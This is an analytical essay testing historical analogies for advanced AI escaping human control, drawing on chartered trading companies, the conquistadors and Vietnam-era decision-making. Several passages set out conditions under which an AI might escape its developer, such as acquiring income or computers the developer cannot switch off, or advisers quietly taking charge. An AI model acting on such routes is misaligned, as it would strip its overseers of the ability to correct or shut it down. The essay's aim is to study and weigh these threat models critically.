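Suppose a company trains one AI system to obey the law and another to obey its chief executive, and both work as intended. Both could pass a test for misalignment. To tell which was safer for everyone else, an inspector would have to find out who could change each system's instructions and whether anyone outside the company would notice the change.

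## Do the cases show a pattern, or were they chosen because they fit?

European rulers chartered many companies to trade and settle overseas, but people who write about AI nearly always choose the English East India Company, which conquered far more than the others. Readers can fairly suspect that they chose it because it supports their point. Whether that matters depends on what makes an argument from analogy work.

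### How an argument from analogy works

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new drugs, chemically similar to morphine, to see if they relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people showed that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of a successful analogy. In this kind of reasoning, two things are alike in some ways, one has a further feature, and someone infers that the other may have it too.

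The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new one. Some rows list known similarities, some list known differences, and the rest list features known only for the familiar case. The conclusion fills in one of these gaps. John Maynard Keynes had earlier called the three groups the positive, negative and neutral analogy. Hesse also asked whether, within each column, the similarities were causally connected to the feature being inferred.

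A long list of similarities is weak evidence without a known connection between them and the conclusion. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they orbit the sun and rotate like the Earth, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but Reid had no evidence that moons and rotation made the Earth habitable.

Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher, requires two things of an argument from analogy. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly linked to the feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think that the same link could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. The link is often a causal mechanism, but it can be a strong correlation. Benjamin Franklin, for example, predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with electricity in the laboratory,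 though he knew of no mechanism linking those properties to the attraction.

Some differences make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes despite the cold, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. The lakes are even better evidence that life could have existed there 3.5 billion years ago, when Mars was probably warmer. The warmth would have made Mars less like Antarctica, but it would also have made it easier for life to survive.

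According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy can support the conclusion that an idea deserves investigation, or the conclusion that it has a certain probability of being true. Schaumann needed only the first, because he could go on to test the drug.

### Testing one sentence

Take the sentence "The East India Company escaped control, so advanced AI may." In Hesse's columns it looks roughly like this:

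| | East India Company | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | People made it for a narrow purpose and gave it broad permissions | Often the same |
| Likeness | Its overseers knew less than it did about what it was doing | Sometimes the same |
| Likeness | Its overseers came to rely on what it produced | Beginning to happen |
| Difference | It needed people, who could refuse | It needs very few once it is running |
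| Difference | News of its actions took months to arrive | Its developer can read the records at once |
| Difference | It had its own taxes and soldiers | It runs on machines its developer controls |
| Not yet known | It escaped the Mughal emperor | Could it escape its developer? |

The claim in the last row is narrower than the original sentence because the Company escaped the emperor's control but not Parliament's. The Company's army in Bengal, paid for with local taxes, can explain this difference. The likenesses can't explain it, since they held for Parliament too.

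That is the sort of link Bartha asks for, and it leads to a better claim, that an AI system might escape its developer if it could pay for computers the developer could not switch off. This claim is less memorable, but people can test whether a system can pay for such computers and try to prevent it.

The Company escaped the emperor's control even though it depended on thousands of soldiers and clerks who might have refused to cooperate, so an AI system that doesn't depend on people could escape more easily. But the Company also benefited from the months its letters took to arrive, and an AI system would have no similar advantage unless its developer neglected to monitor it, which makes escape harder.

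### Six other companies

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, complain that historians have usually studied one company at a time. Comparing several makes the English case look unusual.

| Company and first charter | Main powers | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Company, 1606 | Settling, governing and defending a colony | Neither grew rich nor escaped | A court revoked its charter in 1624 |
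| Dutch East India Company, 1602 | Trade monopoly, war, treaties, forts and justice in Asia | Drifted from trade into ruling large populations | Went bankrupt; the Dutch state dissolved it in 1799 |
| Dutch West India Company, 1621 | Similar powers in the Americas and West Africa | Fought Portugal alongside the Dutch state, and remained dependent on it | Refounded in 1674 and wound up in 1792 |
| Hudson's Bay Company, 1670 | Fur monopoly, justice, forts, and war on Indigenous peoples | Drifted westwards as far as the Pacific | Gave up its powers of government by 1870 |
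| Royal African Company, 1672 | Trade monopoly, forts, courts, and war on non-Christians | Stayed weak and did not escape | Lost its monopoly in 1698 and dissolved in 1752 |
| British South Africa Company, 1889 | Treaties, police and government north of the Transvaal | Overreached by invading the Transvaal | Gave up governing in 1923 and 1924 |

The Jameson Raid is the clearest case of a company overreaching. In December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, who administered the British South Africa Company's territory, led roughly 500 men, mostly company police, into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic. He hoped to support a rising by foreign workers in Johannesburg, but it never properly began, and he surrendered after four days. Cecil Rhodes, the company's founder, had to resign as prime minister of the Cape Colony, and a London court sent Jameson to prison. The British government took command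 of the company's police but left the company governing Rhodesia for another quarter of a century. Historians still argue about how much the British colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, knew beforehand, so the company may not have deceived the government.

The worst act by any of the six companies may not have been overreach. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch East India Company's governor-general, invaded the Banda Islands, then the only source of nutmeg, because the islanders kept selling to other buyers. His men killed, starved, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the islands' perhaps 15,000 people, and the company brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees.

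Distance explains little of this, because the islanders would not have been much safer if Coen had followed his instructions more closely. Some years before, the directors had urged the company to subdue the islands and get rid of their leaders, and they kept the nutmeg monopoly afterwards. At least one Dutch official did claim the freedom to act on his own judgment. London Review of Books' *Outsourcing Empire*, a review of a book by Phillips and Sharman, quotes him saying that the gentlemen at home decided as they saw fit, "but we do things here as we best understand and decide them".

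The Virginia Company shows how easily a ruler could end a company that had neither the revenue nor the soldiers to resist. Most of the colonists it sent died, and in 1622 an attack by the Powhatan people killed about 350 of those who remained. The king ordered an inquiry, and within two years his judges had revoked the charter.

The Royal African Company was weak in a different way. Six in ten of the men it sent to Africa died in their first year, according to the London Review of Books, and only one in ten came home. It depended on West African rulers for protection and for the captives it bought. In 1727 the kingdom of Dahomey, which had its own army and guns, expelled the company from its fort at Whydah. Yet the historian William Pettigrew reckons that the company carried more enslaved Africans to the Americas than any other institution, so a company could do appalling harm without ever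 coming close to escaping control.

### Why a few flourished and most failed

Phillips and Sharman begin with the weakness of European states. Around 1600, rulers wanted overseas trade and territory but could not afford to send their own fleets and armies, so they permitted companies to do it instead.

The companies had advantages over other ways of doing this. They kept their own soldiers and ships, which cost less than buying protection. Investors' money stayed in the company between voyages, so one sunken cargo did not ruin it. A company could also bow to an Asian ruler without humiliating a European king. The Portuguese crown, by contrast, ran its Asian empire directly, through officials who served for three years and had no stake in its revenue. Many of them enriched themselves during those years.

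Other kings tried to copy the companies without giving up control. French kings promised investors that they could manage the business, keep their capital safe and sell their shares freely, and then broke every promise. Nobles who owed fines could pay them by buying shares, which suggests that few people wanted the shares. The king of Portugal got Jewish converts to invest in his Brazil Company by threatening them with the Inquisition, and the company paid only one dividend. The Danish company soon depended almost completely on its king.

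Distance also helped. Blumlo (2022), in a review of *Outsourcing Empire*, explains that governments could more easily interfere with companies in the Atlantic and use them in European wars. The Dutch West India Company captured half of Brazil but spent more than its profits fighting the Portuguese for it. The Hudson's Bay Company, which had only about sixty agents in the 1670s, did much better by staying remote and quiet. It never asked for government aid and refused to name its directors. The British government eventually took over its land in case the United States moved in first, and the company became an ordinary business, whose last department stores closed in 2025.

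From the mid-eighteenth century, company-states lost their advantages. Wars became larger and more expensive, ruling large populations cost more than trade brought in, and European states learned to govern distant territories themselves. Phillips and Sharman conclude that company-states could thrive only while their home states remained fairly weak. When governments revived the model in the late nineteenth century, they kept most of the powers of war and diplomacy for themselves. One of these later companies, the German New Guinea Company, lasted from 1885 to 1899.

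Two objections from reviewers bear on the comparison with AI. Krause, in another review of *Outsourcing Empire*, thinks the book exaggerates how sovereign the companies were, because in law they always acted for European rulers, even if distance let them behave otherwise from day to day. If so, their home governments had lost less control and so had less to recover. A review in Connections criticises the book for treating the smaller companies haphazardly and dismissing the French one. The English copied the methods of the French governor Dupleix, so the French company helped push its rival into conquest even though it counts as a failure.

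The comparison suggests that an artificial agent is most likely to escape control when it has its own income and force, and when its overseer is weak or has come to depend on it. Distance gives the agent time to acquire both income and force. The English East India Company had all of these advantages in Bengal. The Virginia Company had few of them, and the Dutch West India Company had force but needed the state's money.

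The cases also suggest why overseers risk losing control. The French and Danish kings kept control of their companies, which achieved little, while the Dutch and English companies had much more freedom and defeated their rivals. An AI developer that approves every action in advance may similarly lose customers to one that lets its agents work alone. However, the French crown also interfered by taking investors' money, so the French failure is poor evidence that honest supervision would have ruined a company.

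### Why seven cases do not give a probability

None of the seven companies, including the English one, broke free of its home government for good. This might seem to show that such escapes are very rare. But suppose each company independently had the same chance p of escaping. The chance of seeing no escapes among seven would be

(1 − p)⁷

If p were 10 per cent, this would happen 48 per cent of the time, and if p were 35 per cent, about 5 per cent of the time. So seven cases are consistent with any p from 0 to about 35 per cent.

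The result also depends on whose control counts. If rulers in Asia count as overseers, the English company escaped the control of one, and the Dutch company arguably did too, since the king of Mataram in Java signed his realm over to it in 1749. That makes one or two escapes out of seven, or 14 or 29 per cent.

The companies were also not independent of each other. The Dutch East India Company's success encouraged the creation of the West India Company, and the English company's profits drew investors into the Hudson's Bay and Royal African companies. Adding the French, Danish and Portuguese companies would lower the rate of escape, and leaving out the obscure ones would raise it. A precise percentage would therefore mostly reflect which companies were listed, and we would learn nothing new about AI from changing the list in either way.

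The cases are more useful for comparing conditions, such as when the same company escaped one overseer but not another. But a comparison of only seven companies cannot separate the effects of income, force and distance, because companies that had one often had the others.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used different precedents in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts. He argued that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests showed that an AI system might not need overwhelming power to take over.

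Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. All three had few resources, limited local knowledge and quarrelsome colleagues. Kokotajlo thinks they won because they had somewhat better technology and a skill in strategy and diplomacy that came from experience. He argues that an AI system with a similar advantage might take over without miraculous weapons.

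Kokotajlo denied choosing only the cases that suited him. Having thought of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be a similar conquest elsewhere at about the same time, looked for one, and found Afonso. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because someone who searches for another success will not find the failures. Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failures.

In fact they had quite a few. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, took more than 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539. He conquered nothing, and he and about half of his men died there. Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, died in Chile in 1553 fighting the Mapuche, who kept much of their land for another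 three centuries. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to other traders.

De Soto is the most awkward case for Kokotajlo's explanation, because he had the same weapons as Pizarro and had learned from the same campaign. Unlike Pizarro, he had no emperor to capture. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a single ruler whose orders people obeyed, and many subjects who resented him. The conquests may therefore be better evidence of how vulnerable a centralised state can be than of how small an advantage an attacker needs.

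Disease is the most common objection. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a Macmillan textbook, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. In replies to readers, Kokotajlo pointed out that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had got a long way, and that it also killed his allies. He is right that it cannot explain Afonso's victories. But an epidemic had struck the Incas before Pizarro arrived, and they were fighting a civil war. Kokotajlo accepted that if disease mattered a great deal, the lesson would be that a small group with a modest advantage can win during general chaos. That would still be worrying, though less so in quiet times.

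Kokotajlo mentions the local allies, and his figures show how much they mattered. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his force. One could equally say that the Aztecs' enemies overthrew them with Spanish help and that the Spaniards then betrayed their allies. Kokotajlo sensibly concludes from this that an AI takeover might look like a war between groups of people, one of which had AI advisers and later found that the advisers were in charge.

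Cortés also overreached, since he had no permission for his expedition. He defeated the men who came to arrest him, and the king later made him governor because he had conquered an empire. But he remained subject to the crown, which replaced him with a viceroy within fifteen years.

One reader asked why takeovers are not more common today if small groups can carry them out. He first suggested that leading countries might punish anyone who tried. No such power protected the Aztecs. Protection from an AI system would depend on who else has capable systems and which side those systems take.

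### Longer lists

Others who worry about superintelligence have collected dozens of precedents, including the Norman Conquest, the Bolshevik seizure of power, the Manchu conquest of China, the East India Company and cancer, which diverts the body's blood supply to feed its own growth. A popular recent example is Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI within five days of the board dismissing him in November 2023.

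Several analogies that support the same conclusion can strengthen an argument, but not if they were chosen because they support it. Many of these examples have an obvious counterpart that ended differently. Three weeks before the Battle of Hastings, the English destroyed another large and experienced invading army, led by Harald Hardrada of Norway. In 1920 German soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a new government, which collapsed within days when workers went on strike and officials refused to cooperate. Steve Jobs, unlike Altman, did not return for more than ten years after Apple dismissed him.

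These failures let us ask what the successes had in common, but they don't prove that takeovers are unlikely. Altman had the support of nearly all of OpenAI's staff and its largest investor, which Jobs did not have at Apple. Someone asking whether people could still switch off an AI system would therefore look at who depended on it and whether they would fight to keep it. Cancer is a less helpful analogy, because a tumour has no overseer who made it, gave it instructions or relied on its work.

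A long list may still persuade someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction, because it shows that weaker groups have sometimes overcome stronger ones and that institutions do outgrow their purposes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, this makes a danger plausible enough to investigate, but a hundred more examples picked the same way would not make it more probable.

### When leaders rely on an analogy

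The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 analogies for AI in *AI Is Like…* (2023) and argued that the choice of analogy can influence what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda and how courts apply old laws to AI. An official who thinks of AI as a chartered company may want licences that expire. One who thinks of it as Cortés will want to prevent its deployment, and one who thinks of it as electricity may want to give everyone access as soon as possible.

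In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how historical comparisons affected the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He studied the records of President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers from 1965, when they began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. They talked about the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but Khong found that the Korean War influenced them most.

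If Vietnam was like Korea, then one country was invading another and American troops could stop it. China might also join in if the Americans went too far, as it had in 1950. Khong argues that this helps to explain why American leaders neither withdrew nor invaded the North. On his account, the analogy shaped the options they were willing to consider as well as what they told the public. He also drew on psychology to argue that people tend to choose a precedent for its surface resemblance and then keep it when the evidence turns against it.

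George Ball, the under-secretary of state, had listed the differences between the Korean and Vietnam wars in an October 1964 memorandum. South Korea had had a stable government, a United Nations mandate and a population that was not yet tired of war. The North had invaded it openly with a large army, whereas the fighters in South Vietnam had infiltrated slowly or already lived there. Ball thought the French defeat in Indochina was the better guide.

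In June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, made his own list of differences to show that the French comparison was misleading. He argued that France, unlike the United States, had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war with a divided government at home. Most of these differences were real at the time. But the Americans were in much the same position as the French on the question that mattered, which was whether a foreign army could defeat an enemy with strong local support by propping up a weak government.
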